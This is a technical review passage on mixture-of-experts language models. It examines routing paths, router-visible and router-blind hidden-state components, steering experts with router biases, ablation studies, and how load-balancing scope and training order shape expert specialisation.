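A colon has several uses, so its path is a better test of context. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey traced 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths formed three bundles, one for variable types in program code (as in "a: int"), one for lists or explanations, and one for times of day. The researchers had other language models write the texts, and drew a separate plot for each use.

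All three plots use the same order of experts within each layer, chosen to reduce crossing lines, so the ordering doesn't cause the differences between them. However, the paper doesn't quantify how often colons with the same use shared an expert, or how much the bundles overlapped.

It is also unclear which part of the context separates the bundles. The colon follows a digit in "09:30" and a variable name in "a: int", so the preceding token alone might distinguish many of the cases, as might the difference between code and prose. A stricter test would add colons in Bible verses and ratios, such as "5:3", which also follow digits but don't indicate time. If these took the same route as the colons in times of day, the route would reflect the neighbouring digits more than the colon's function.

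### Paths shared across languages

Ye and colleagues also looked for different tokens that follow the same path. They ran about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens whose top-ranked experts matched in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with a similar meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. A third contained brand names, including Adidas, McDonald's and the Chinese name for Lenovo.

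Bandarkar and colleagues found that differences in routing between languages are smallest in the middle layers, and *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same for English, Chinese and Arabic. Some of that similarity could come from general-purpose experts, but this would not easily account for individual words with related meanings sharing the same nine experts in a row.

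Ye and colleagues conclude that individual experts are polysemantic but paths are "monosemantic", meaning each path has one coherent use. They call the path the natural unit for interpreting these models. They describe their examples as representative of thousands of similar groups, but do not say what proportion of all groups with a shared path are this coherent.

Grouping tokens by long paths would produce narrow groups even if no expert had a coherent role. Nine layers of 32 experts allow $32^9$ paths, or about 35 trillion. If each layer assigned each kind of token to an expert at random, two unrelated kinds would have a 1 in 32 chance of sharing an expert in any one layer, and about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of doing so in all nine. Tokens with the same nine-layer path would then nearly always be of the same kind, even if each expert handled many unrelated kinds. In a real model, similar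 hidden states get similar router scores, so tokens whose hidden states stay close from layer to layer will often follow the same path.

Grouping tokens by their paths through a model with random routers would show how much of the coherence this explains. Gu and colleagues trained such a model, keeping its routers at their random starting weights. They found that it made worse predictions than the model with trained routers, but did not include it in their analysis of paths. If its paths also grouped "said" with "explained", the coherence would come mainly from the hidden states and not from what the routers had learned.

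### The part of a hidden state that the router uses

To explain why paths follow meaning, Ye and colleagues split each hidden state into a router-visible part, which determines the router's scores, and a router-blind part, which doesn't affect them. Each score is the dot product of the hidden state with one row of $R$, so the part perpendicular to every row doesn't change any score.

Suppose each hidden state has three numbers and the router's rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). For the hidden state (1.5, 0.8, 3), the visible part is (1.5, 0.8, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 3). The router's scores are 1.5 and 0.8 whatever the third number is.

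Real rows rarely line up with the axes, so the researchers use the singular value decomposition,

$$R = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ that go with non-zero singular values are perpendicular directions of length one, and together they span the same space as the router's rows. Keeping only these columns, we get

$$h_{\text{vis}} = VV^{\top}h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = (I - VV^{\top})h.$$

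The two parts add up to $h$. Because $V^{\top}V = I$, the scores from the blind part are

$$R\,h_{\text{blind}} = U\Sigma\,(V^{\top} - V^{\top}VV^{\top})\,h = U\Sigma\,(V^{\top} - V^{\top})\,h = 0.$$

The blind part of a hidden state therefore cannot affect the choice of expert in that layer. Some changes in the visible part don't affect it either, because raising every score equally leaves the selection unchanged.

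The visible part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts. That is at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions (6%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 (1%) in gpt-oss-20b. This difference in size affects how to interpret every comparison between the two parts.

### Predicting the next layer's expert

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the top-ranked expert from each part of the hidden state. They tested six models, and the table shows approximate accuracies.

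| Part used by the probe | Expert in the current layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% result is a check on the method, since the visible part determines the routing. The 67% result shows that a probe can predict routing from information that has no influence on it. This is possible because both parts come from the same token in the same context, so each helps predict the other.

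The researchers focus mainly on the next layer. They argue that the features behind one routing decision soon stop mattering, and that experts turn the blind part of the hidden state into the signal for the next decision. They say the visible part contains almost no information about the next choice, but 35% is far above chance, which is 1–3% in models with 32 to 128 experts per layer.

The blind part's advantage also comes partly from its size. It contains nearly all the dimensions, so if the next router's rows pointed in random directions, 94% to 99% of their squared length would on average fall in the current layer's blind part. That part would then contain most of what the next router uses, whatever the experts did. Showing that experts prepare the next routing decision would require changing an expert's output and measuring the effect on the next layer's choice of experts.

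A similar caution applies to their finding that the visible part changes more between neighbouring layers than the blind part. Each layer's router has its own rows, so the visible parts at two layers lie in different small subspaces and could differ even if the hidden state stayed the same.

### Meaning, token identity and size

Ye and colleagues also used probes to find where the models represent a token's language, position and identity. In all six models, the blind part held more of this information than the visible part, especially in the middle layers. They conclude that these features do not drive the choice of expert through most of the network.

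The middle layers route translated texts similarly, which offers some support for the conclusion about language. The conclusion about token identity is too strong, because both *RouterInterp* and Hayashi and colleagues found that the token still predicts routing there to some extent.

The visible part may give low results because it is small. The identity probe had to tell 100 common tokens apart, which is harder with 32 numbers than with the remaining 2,848. A fair comparison would use random 32-dimensional parts of the hidden state. If the visible part held less information about token identity than those did, the router would really be discarding that information. The paper reports no such comparison.

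The same problem affects the best-known figures in the paper. Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, using the visible part, the blind part or the whole hidden state. They grouped tokens that stayed in matching clusters from layer 8 to layer 16 and drew ten tokens from each of 100 groups. After removing the roughly 5% of groups that an automated judge could not interpret, they counted the different token types in each sample. The samples averaged 4.3 token types for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole hidden state.

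Groups based on the blind part therefore consisted almost entirely of one repeated token, while groups based on the visible part contained different tokens with something in common. This suggests that the router responds to features that different words share. Hayashi and colleagues similarly suggest that, in the middle layers, different tokens in their C programs come to have similar hidden states when they share enough context.

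But the figure of 4.3 is for clusters of hidden states, not for tokens that share an exact expert path. A sample of ten with 4.3 types contains many repeats, so token identity still had a considerable influence. Some of the difference between 4.3 and 1.1 may come from the number of dimensions, because clusters based on only a few can merge tokens that the others would separate. The judge's high pass rate does not rule this out, since it was at least 95% for all three methods, and a group made up of one repeated token is easy to interpret.

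Two words can take the same path through the experts and still be processed differently. The router ignores the blind part of a hidden state, but the selected experts receive the whole state. Because the blind part includes information about language, "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents may activate different neurons within each expert, even if they go to the same top-ranked expert in nine successive layers. Comparing the neurons that two such words activate along their shared path would test this directly, but neither group of researchers has done so.

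## Forcing tokens onto chosen experts

A routing record always shows an expert together with the context in which the router selected it. If the router sends the colon in "09:30" along its usual path and the model then predicts digits, the prediction could be due to the experts on that path or to the hidden state that led the router to select them. A researcher can separate the two by forcing a token onto an expert that the router would not have selected and checking whether the model's output matches that expert's supposed role.

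Forcing a token onto a chosen expert changes the expert but not the hidden state. If an expert raises the probability of "gospel" after "Let me tell you about", a phrase with no religious content, the expert's own weights must be responsible, which is evidence of intrinsic specialisation.

Few interventions use such foreign contexts. The trigger-target tests by Herbst and colleagues used prompts that should activate the expert anyway, and Bandarkar and colleagues promoted mathematics experts only while the model was solving mathematics problems.

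### Adding a bias to the router's scores

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced tokens onto whole paths, mostly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build a path for religion, they ran words such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" through the model and recorded each word's top-ranked expert at every layer. The path consists of the expert that ranked first most often at each layer.

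While the model generated text, they added a fixed bias $\beta$ to that expert's router score, usually 8, in layers 16 to 31. The router still chose the other seven experts. Qwen3 rescales the selected weights to sum to one, so if the target would have had weight $g$ among the selected experts without the bias, its new weight $g'$ satisfies

$$\frac{g'}{1-g'} = e^{\beta}\,\frac{g}{1-g}.$$

For $\beta = 8$, the factor $e^{\beta}$ is about 2,980. An expert that would have had 0.8% of the weight gets 96%, leaving 4% for the other seven experts combined. Athmaram and colleagues report a weight close to 96% for steered experts. A naturally top-ranked expert gets about 42%.

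Such a large change could disturb the output whichever expert it favoured. The main control is therefore a random path, which applies the same bias to a randomly drawn expert in each layer. Some tests also used experts matched to the target for how often the router selects them or for the size of their output.

Athmaram and colleagues argue that each expert receives the same input as before, so any change in the output must come from the choice of experts. But the input is the same only in the first steered layer. The forced expert in that layer changes the hidden state passed to later layers, and by layer 31 the token has already passed through 15 forced experts. The experiment therefore tests a sequence of experts in a context that becomes more like their usual one with depth, so it can't show what each expert does alone.

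### A colon that leads to digits

In Python code, the colon in "total:" usually introduces a type, such as "int" or "float". Athmaram and colleagues forced such colons onto the path that colons take in clock times, this time in layers 8 to 39, and let the model continue. Digits rose from 8.7% of the output to 79.2%, compared with 1.8% for the random path. Athmaram and colleagues report this as a 44-fold increase over the random path. The ninefold increase over the unsteered model is more cautious, because the random path suppressed digits.

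They found effects in the same direction for all six ways of moving a colon from one of its three uses to another. Tokens typical of the target use became 2 to 40 times as probable as they were under the random path.

This is good evidence that part of the path's role stays the same when the context changes. But that part seems narrower than "time of day". The steered model wrote strings such as "188108824081" and "843.01", and none of the printed examples is a clock time. Colons in clock times have digits on both sides, so the path may only be for continuing a number.

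The model also conditions on its own output, so once it has written a digit, another digit becomes more likely even without steering. To test how much this matters, Athmaram and colleagues steered only some of the 12 generated tokens.

| Tokens steered | Share of digits in the output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| The first | 0.21 |
| The first four | 0.60 |
| All except the first four | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

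If the first four tokens were all digits and the other eight behaved as usual, the share would be about 0.39, treating all tokens as equally long. The observed share was 0.60, so digits must have kept appearing well after the steering stopped, as self-reinforcement predicts. Steering only the first token is less informative, because one digit followed by normal text would already give 0.16.

Steering that started late had a weaker effect than steering the first four tokens, even though it covered twice as many tokens. By then the model had usually begun to write a type, so the surrounding text still influenced how much effect forcing the same experts had.

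### Religious words in neutral sentences

A path built from "prayer" might just make the model repeat "prayer" instead of steering it towards religion. Athmaram and colleagues therefore built the religion path from 20 Chinese words. They used it to steer 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", and measured the probability of English words about religion.

English religious words became 7.1 times as probable as under the random path. On a second list of words, not used to build the path, the ratio was 12.4. The effect was positive for 54 of the 60 prompts on the main list and 57 on the second, and it was larger than the effect of any of 30 random paths. A path for money gave a ratio of 3.6 on its main list but had no effect on its second.

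The Chinese words and the English prompts share neither vocabulary nor subject, so this is a stronger test of intrinsic specialisation than a change between two similar texts. However, the probability of a religious word rose from a very low base, from 0.12% to 0.83% per token, and the generated text changed little. For money, where the paper gives figures, about 1% of the generated words were on the topic, no more than under the random path.

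Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits reinforce themselves and topic words do not, but they tested only the claim about digits. A simpler explanation is that religious words were much less probable than the tokens typical of a time. At 0.83% per token, a religious word would appear in about one in six 20-token continuations, compared with one in forty at 0.12%. Steering a colon onto the clock-time path gave the tokens typical of a time a probability of 46%. A researcher could test the two explanations by inserting one religious word into the text by hand and checking whether others follow.

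### Two topics out of nine

Steering worked strongly for only two of the nine topics, religion and money. It worked weakly for law, with no effect on law's second word list, and did not work reliably for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. Athmaram and colleagues tested whether steering works better for topics with more distinctive or rarer vocabulary, but neither property predicted how well it worked.

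Religious words also became more likely under paths for other topics. On the usual natural-log scale, the religion path multiplied the odds of religious words by about 13, relative to the random path. The nature path multiplied them by about 5, while lowering the odds of nature words by a third. The law path raised the odds of religious words slightly more than those of legal words. Some of the religion path's apparent effect may therefore arise because religious words generally become more likely when certain experts dominate. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the religion path still raised the odds of religious words more than the other paths did.

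Medicine and food may still have experts with a stable role, despite the six failures. A path contains only one expert per layer, and the work on a topic may be spread over several. The router may also send words about a topic to experts that process those words without making similar words more likely to come next.

### How much weight the expert needs

A forced expert might have an effect only because it gets far more weight than the router would ever give it. Athmaram and colleagues tested this by putting the religion experts, or random ones, in the selected set at a range of weights.

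At a weight of 0.42, typical of a top-ranked expert, religious words were 3.45 times as probable as in the unsteered model (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 9.82). At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared, with a ratio of 0.95. Random experts did not raise the probability at any weight. When the researchers used the full bias, the religion path also had a larger effect than experts matched for frequency of selection and for output size. They conclude that the choice of expert determines the direction of the effect and the expert's weight determines its size.

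They set these weights before the model rescaled them, so the experts received about 0.55 and 0.27. The successful test therefore used the experts somewhat more strongly than the model naturally does. Its ratio of 2.91 on the second word list was not statistically significant.

If the top-ranked expert has 42% of the weight, the other seven average about 8% each, well below the 27% at which the effect vanished. Most selections counted in a routing record may therefore be too weak to have this kind of effect on their own. *MoE Lens* (2026) likewise reports that a single expert is enough to approximate a layer's full output when the model predicts the next token. The weaker selections might still matter together, and the confidence interval at the 27% weight, from 0.49 to 1.81, leaves room for a modest effect.

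### Weak and absent effects in other models

Athmaram and colleagues also steered three smaller models towards religion, with much less success.

| Model | Experts selected | Topics with a path of their own, out of six | Religious words, relative to the random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2 |

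They conclude that steering depends on whether a topic has its own path. The table offers little support for this, because Qwen1.5-MoE steers better than OLMoE even though it has separate paths for only three of the six topics and OLMoE has them for all six.

A technical difference explains part of OLMoE's failure. OLMoE does not rescale its routing weights, so the bias raised the total weight of the selected experts from about 0.4 to 0.98 and more than doubled the scale of the layer's output. Before this was corrected, the clock-time path had no effect on digits. Restoring the normal total raised the share of digits from 0.043 to 0.281, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The religion path still left religious words slightly less probable than in the unsteered model, and it beat the random path only because the random path lowered them further.

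### Experts that always write the same vector

The clearest effects of promotion come from a model whose design almost guarantees them. In the small model of *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, each expert has a single neuron:

$$E_i(h) = u_i\,\mathrm{Swish}(w_i \cdot h).$$

Context can change only how much of the fixed vector $u_i$ the expert adds, and since Swish never falls below about −0.28, the expert can't subtract much of it. An expert whose vector raises "before" and "after" will raise them in any context that activates it strongly.

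Ternovtsii and Bilak promoted an expert by moving the token's position in routing space towards the expert's learned position. They promoted an expert in words about time on 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for". The probability of time words rose on 98% of the prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Promoting a geographical expert raised the probability of geographical words on 90% of 39 prompts, with a median increase of 56%. Moving a token's position also changes its similarity to every other expert in the layer, so some of these effects may come from neighbouring experts.

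They also tested experts by removing them or replacing their output. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing the top expert in one layer cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Replacing the geographical expert's output vector lowered the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts but did not change it on control prompts.

Blocking the time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. The random expert is a weak control. Each routing step selects only 4 of 1,024 experts, so a random one would rarely have been in use. Blocking another expert that the router had selected would be a fairer comparison.

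The interventions also worked with an ordinary linear router, so they don't require the special router, but they probably do require single-neuron experts. A Qwen3 expert has hundreds of neurons, and a new context can activate a different group of them. Even a vector that is the same in every context can promote several unrelated groups of words. Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15% of the single-neuron experts to have one clear theme, and about 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

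### When the role needs the right input

An expert may have a stable role that it cannot perform in a foreign context. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, provide a possible example. They gave models prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and added noise to the subject's embedding, which weakened the preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. They then restored a single expert's noise-free contribution.

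In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the contribution of expert 69 in layer 44 produced about half as much recovery as restoring the whole layer. Using the same expert's contribution from a different fact produced no recovery. So what the expert adds depends on the fact and is not a general boost for correct answers, although its role may be the same each time.

Forcing such an expert onto "Let me tell you about" might have no visible effect, because there is no fact to complete. That failed promotion would not show that the expert lacks the role. To test for the role, a researcher would also need to supply a suitable input, such as a geography question that the router normally sends elsewhere.

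The Mixtral results suggest another reason for failure. Lu and colleagues found that neither active expert in the chosen layer helped more than the other, but the selected pair did better than other pairs. If a task depends on a combination of experts, promoting one of them may not reproduce the combined effect.

### Experts in heavy use and experts that matter

A natural guess is that the best experts to intervene on are those that a domain uses most. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, compared such "domain experts" with "driver experts", whose scores have the greatest effect on the model's predictions. To find domain experts, they combined the share of a domain's tokens that reach an expert, $A_i$, with a measure of uncertainty, $H_i$:

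$$S_i = (1 - H_i)\,A_i, \qquad H_i = \text{average of } -g_i \log g_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the expert's softmax weight among the selected experts. With natural logarithms, $-g_i \log g_i$ is at most 0.37, so the first factor stays between 0.63 and 1 and the score depends mostly on how often the expert is used. An expert that gets 80% of the tokens always outranks one that gets 40%. Like the specialisation score in *DBES*, this score involves no comparison between domains.

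To find driver experts, they added a perturbation of size one to the router's scores and measured how far the distribution over next tokens moved from $P$ to $Q_i$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_i) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q_i(x)}.$$

They then multiplied each group's router scores by a factor below one, such as 0.8, and repeated the tasks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

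| Task | Group weakened | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in dialogue | Domain experts | 7.3 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| | Driver experts | 8.3 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics | Domain experts | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| | Driver experts | 4.9 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| MMLU | Domain experts | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| | Driver experts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Weakening the driver experts did more damage than weakening the domain experts on the first two tasks in every model. On MMLU, weakening the domain experts did more damage in two of the three models. Heavy use and causal importance therefore overlap only partly, but the comparison is flawed. Hu and colleagues chose driver experts for their sensitivity to changes in router scores, then tested them by changing router scores, which favours them. The tables include no randomly chosen experts as a baseline. Multiplying a negative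 score by 0.8 raises it, so the change may not always have weakened an expert.

They also report gains from multiplying the scores by a factor such as 1.2. For mathematics, the results for domain and driver experts are identical to four decimal places in all three models. One row was probably copied by mistake, because weakening the two groups gave different results, so they cannot be the same experts.

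In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested more strictly whether an expert's use indicates its importance. For 200 tokens at each of five layers in three models, they ranked the experts active on each token by a general statistic, such as how often the router selects them across all texts. They then removed the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked expert in turn. None of the four statistics they tried reliably indicated which removal would harm the model's prediction more. The expert's routing weight on that token was a reliable indicator only in the last layer of OLMoE.

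Both studies tested experts on text that the router already sent to them. They measured which experts a prediction depends on, but not whether an expert would do the same job on other text.

### Removal and promotion can disagree

Suppose three experts each add 3 points to the score for "church", and the model writes "church" if the total exceeds 2. In a sermon all three are active, and removing one leaves 6 points, so the model still writes "church". In a neutral text none is active, and adding any one of them is enough to produce "church". Promotion therefore makes each expert look decisive, even though the model can do without any one of them in the sermon.

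In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified network model. The effect of inserting a component's activity from another input depends on the difference between its activity on the two inputs. The effect of removing the component depends only on its activity on the present input. Neither effect limits the size of the other.

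This kind of redundancy seems common. Engmann and colleagues removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts from OLMoE, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, this raised the average loss by less than 0.083. In the last layer, removing two experts raised it by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. Finding no damage after removing one expert from an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the expert has no role.

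Removing a group of experts can overcome some of this redundancy. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, chose groups of 16 experts in Cohere's Command A+ model for three languages and three kinds of task. They decided in advance that a group would pass only if blocking it damaged every other category at most a third as much as its own. Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Blocking it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 and on English, the worst affected of the other languages, by 0.43.

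The groups seem to be lists of expert numbers that the researchers blocked in every layer. If so, each group mixes unrelated networks from different layers, and the test may have missed more selective groups within single layers. The result for Arabic is harder to dismiss, because this mixing should have made a selective effect less likely.

Removing these experts damages a model's Arabic, but forcing them into an English sentence wouldn't necessarily make the model write Arabic. Athmaram and colleagues report that they could not steer Qwen3's language at all by changing its path through the experts, though they based part of this finding on a single token position. The models differ, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. An expert could well be necessary for processing Arabic without being able to produce it from an English hidden state.

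Removing an expert also requires deciding what, if anything, replaces it. Salomone and colleagues let the router select replacements, while Engmann and colleagues set the expert's output to zero. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) compares four ways of switching off the same experts and finds that the effect on performance depends on how the method treats the remaining weights.

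Athmaram and colleagues tried both promotion and removal in one model. On prompts about religion, they removed a religion-path expert that the router had selected on its own, then compared this with removing a matched expert outside the path. Removing the religion-path expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more, but the confidence interval ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. The same test on clock times could show little, because the model already gave the relevant tokens a probability of 99.98%.

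This removal affected one expert in one layer, whereas the promotion affected 16 layers at once. A fair comparison would block the entire religion path while the model continues a sermon and, as a control, block another path that is used just as heavily. Athmaram and colleagues leave that test to future work.

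## How training affects specialisation

Athmaram and colleagues could steer Qwen3-30B-A3B towards religion but had little success with OLMoE, although both models have linear routers that select eight experts per token. Finished models like these differ in data, size and training method, so comparing them cannot show what causes such a difference. Finding the cause requires training models for the purpose, ideally changing only one choice between them. Several of these experiments vary load balancing, which acts directly on the router.

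### Balancing each text or a whole batch

In a large training run, each processor handles a small part of the batch, often only a few texts from one domain. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that common training software computes the balancing term separately for each part and then averages the results. If a part contains only code, the term pushes the router to spread code over every expert. They instead add up how many tokens each expert receives across all the processors before computing the term, so the router has to balance only the batch as a whole.

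Suppose a layer has eight experts and selects one per token, and the batch contains four texts of equal length: code, mathematics, news and Chinese. The router splits each text's tokens evenly between two experts that no other text uses, and chooses each token's expert with near certainty. For the code alone, $f_i$ and $P_i$ are 1/2 for two experts and 0 for the other six, so the balancing term $\alpha N \sum f_i P_i$ is $8\alpha(1/4 + 1/4) = 4\alpha$. For the four texts together, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/8, so the term is $\alpha$, its value when tokens are spread evenly across all the experts.

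| How the router divides the texts | Term when balancing each text | Term when balancing all four |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts for each kind of text | $4\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Every text spread over all eight experts | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |

Balancing expert use within each text penalises the specialised arrangement, while balancing it across all four texts together penalises both arrangements equally. With the second method the router can specialise, but it will reserve experts for code only if that improves the model's predictions.

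Balancing text by text should also limit how far routing can depend on context. The subject and language usually stay the same throughout a text, while the tokens vary. A router that has to spread each text's tokens evenly across experts therefore can't rely much on subject or language, and has to use properties that vary within the text, such as word class. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the early counts in Mixtral and OpenMoE found patterns by token rather than by subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that their Proposition 2 may explain the same effect, because all the tokens in a small batch have more features in common.

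### What a more varied batch changes

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) and accuracy on MMLU, first with narrow balancing and then with wide balancing.

| Total parameters | Texts balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4, 512 | 8.167, 8.038 | 41.6%, 43.5% |
| 15 billion | 16, 512 | 5.778, 5.603 | 60.0%, 60.8% |
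| 43 billion | 8, at least 128 | 5.862, 5.779 | 55.0%, 57.3% |

Wide balancing also made expert use differ more between domains. With narrow balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, and tokens from literature were spread about equally across most experts. With wide balancing, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematical tokens. Three collections of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code.

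These counts are by domain, so vocabulary could explain part of the difference. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the specialisation more rigorously. A direct test would put the same word in two contexts and compare how the two versions of a model route it.

Balancing over a wider scope covers both more tokens and more varied ones. To separate these effects, the researchers computed the balancing counts from a random sample of the whole batch that had only as many tokens as one small part of it. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost the same as with full wide balancing, so the variety of the tokens matters more than their number. When the researchers instead kept narrow balancing but reduced its term to an eighth of the usual weight, perplexity was still higher, at 8.159.

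The effect of wide balancing also depends on when in training it is used. In a longer run of the smallest model, perplexity was 7.383 with narrow balancing throughout and 7.199 with wide balancing throughout. Switching from narrow to wide after a tenth of training closed about half of this gap, and switching halfway closed a third. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routes that settle early, as OpenMoE's did. But switching from wide to narrow halfway raised perplexity to 7.373, which removed nearly all the benefit. Early routes therefore may not be permanent, though the paper reports only the loss after these switches, not the experts' preferences.

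*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 training configurations, using small models with one mixture-of-experts layer and Wikipedia articles in eight languages. It measured specialisation as the share of each expert's tokens that came from the expert's main language. Balancing over more texts allowed experts to be both more specialised and more evenly used, which confirmed the importance of scope. The choice of balancing method mattered little. However, the languages have different scripts, so the language of many tokens is clear without any context, and an expert for Thai, for example, could specialise on token identity alone.

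### Rewarding differences between domains

Wide balancing leaves the router free to separate domains. In *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a training term that rewards this separation. For each domain in a batch, they average the router's softmax probabilities over all its tokens. They then measure the difference $D$ between two domains' averages with the entropy formula that Herbst and colleagues used to score experts, so $D$ is 0 when the averages are identical.

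Training then minimises the average of $-\log(D + \epsilon)$ over all pairs of domains, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Because of the logarithm, a given increase in $D$ lowers the loss most for pairs of domains that use nearly the same experts.

Specialisation by domain need not conflict with load balancing. Suppose a layer has four equally used experts and the router is certain about every token. The routing then varies by 2 bits in total, because picking one of four equally likely options takes two yes-or-no questions. If code and news each use all four experts equally, all of this variation is within the domains. If code uses two experts and news uses the other two, 1 bit is between the domains and 1 bit is within them. Li and colleagues prove that the between-domain and within-domain variation always add up to the total, so training can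 shift variation from one to the other while the load stays even.

They trained models on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematics, with either three domain labels or 49 labels based on language and topic. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Total parameters | No added term | 3 labels | 49 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
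| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

The gains are small and come mostly from one or two tests. Half of the 1.06-point gain for the largest model with 49 labels comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the score rose from 29.83% to 33.56%. All the scores on this test are multiples of 1/295, which suggests a gain of 11 correct answers out of 295. Li and colleagues also report lower language-modelling loss at every size, and loss is less sensitive to a handful of questions. They did not vary the scope of load balancing, so the term might help less in a model whose balancing already lets experts specialise.

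To measure functional specialisation, they shuffled the rows of one layer's router at a time, which sent all the tokens meant for one expert to another. In most layers this raised perplexity more in the models with the added term, and with 49 labels the rise was far larger in layer 4. The experts had become less interchangeable, but each may still have had several roles, since an expert with ten unrelated uses would also do badly on another expert's tokens.

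### English first, German later

The order of the training data might also shape experts' roles. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on English for eight epochs (rounds of training), then raised the share of German from 20% to 50% over the next eight. They trained a second model on a constant mixture of 80% English and 20% German.

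They tested three categories of word. Lexical probes were mostly irregular forms, such as "became"; grammatical probes were regular past tenses and auxiliary verbs; and syntactic probes included conjunctions such as the German "weil" ("because"). With $p(e,c)$ for the share of routing probability that goes to expert $e$ from category $c$, they computed the mutual information

$$I = \sum_{e}\sum_{c} p(e,c)\,\log\frac{p(e,c)}{p(e)\,p(c)}.$$

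This measure is 0 if the three categories use the experts identically. If the categories are equally common, its maximum is 1.10 with natural logarithms. The table shows the values for layer 5, where the association was strongest, in two training runs with different random starting points.

| Training | Run | Both languages | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 1 | 0.115 | 0.103 | 0.144 |
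| English first | 2 | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.063 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.260 | 0.646 | 0.112 |
| Mixed | 2 | 0.113 | 0.078 | 0.213 |

Gopinath and colleagues conclude that starting with English produces a stable balance between the languages, whereas mixed training favours one language at random. The first run fits this conclusion well. In the second, the ratio of the higher value to the lower is 2.3 with English first and 2.7 with mixed training, a small difference. The language with the higher value also changed between runs under both kinds of training. Two runs of each are too few to establish the effect.

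The two models saw similar amounts of each language overall, but the staged model finished training on 50% German data and the other on 20%, so either early or recent exposure could explain a difference between them.

Mutual information cannot separate a word's category from its identity here. The English conjunctions in the test sentences included only 21 different words, and the auxiliaries only 17. A router that responded only to token identity could score well by sending "because" and "although" to one expert and "was" and "were" to another. The researchers shuffled the category labels between sentences, which shows that the association is not due to chance but doesn't rule out this explanation. Testing on words that the comparison had not used would be a better control.

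In the same study, a router frozen at its starting weights scored 0.027, so most of the main model's association depended on training the router. Halving the weight of the balancing term raised the score from 0.115 to 0.148, and selecting four experts instead of three raised it to 0.238. But the two mixed runs differed by 0.147 despite identical settings, so single runs are not enough to establish that either change had an effect.

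### One choice of experts for a whole text

A more drastic way to tie experts to subjects is to send every token in a text to the same experts. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, compared this with ordinary routing in small models with four experts per layer, two of them active. On Wikipedia text in four languages, perplexity was 9.91 when the router chose experts for each token and 10.67 when it chose them for the whole text.

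Adding experts helped only when each token was routed separately. With two experts active, raising the total from two to six lowered perplexity from 10.76 to 9.47 under token routing, but left it at about 10.7 under whole-text routing. The two methods also computed routing weights differently. That difference probably does not explain the gap, because whole-text routing did slightly better when there were only two experts and both always ran.

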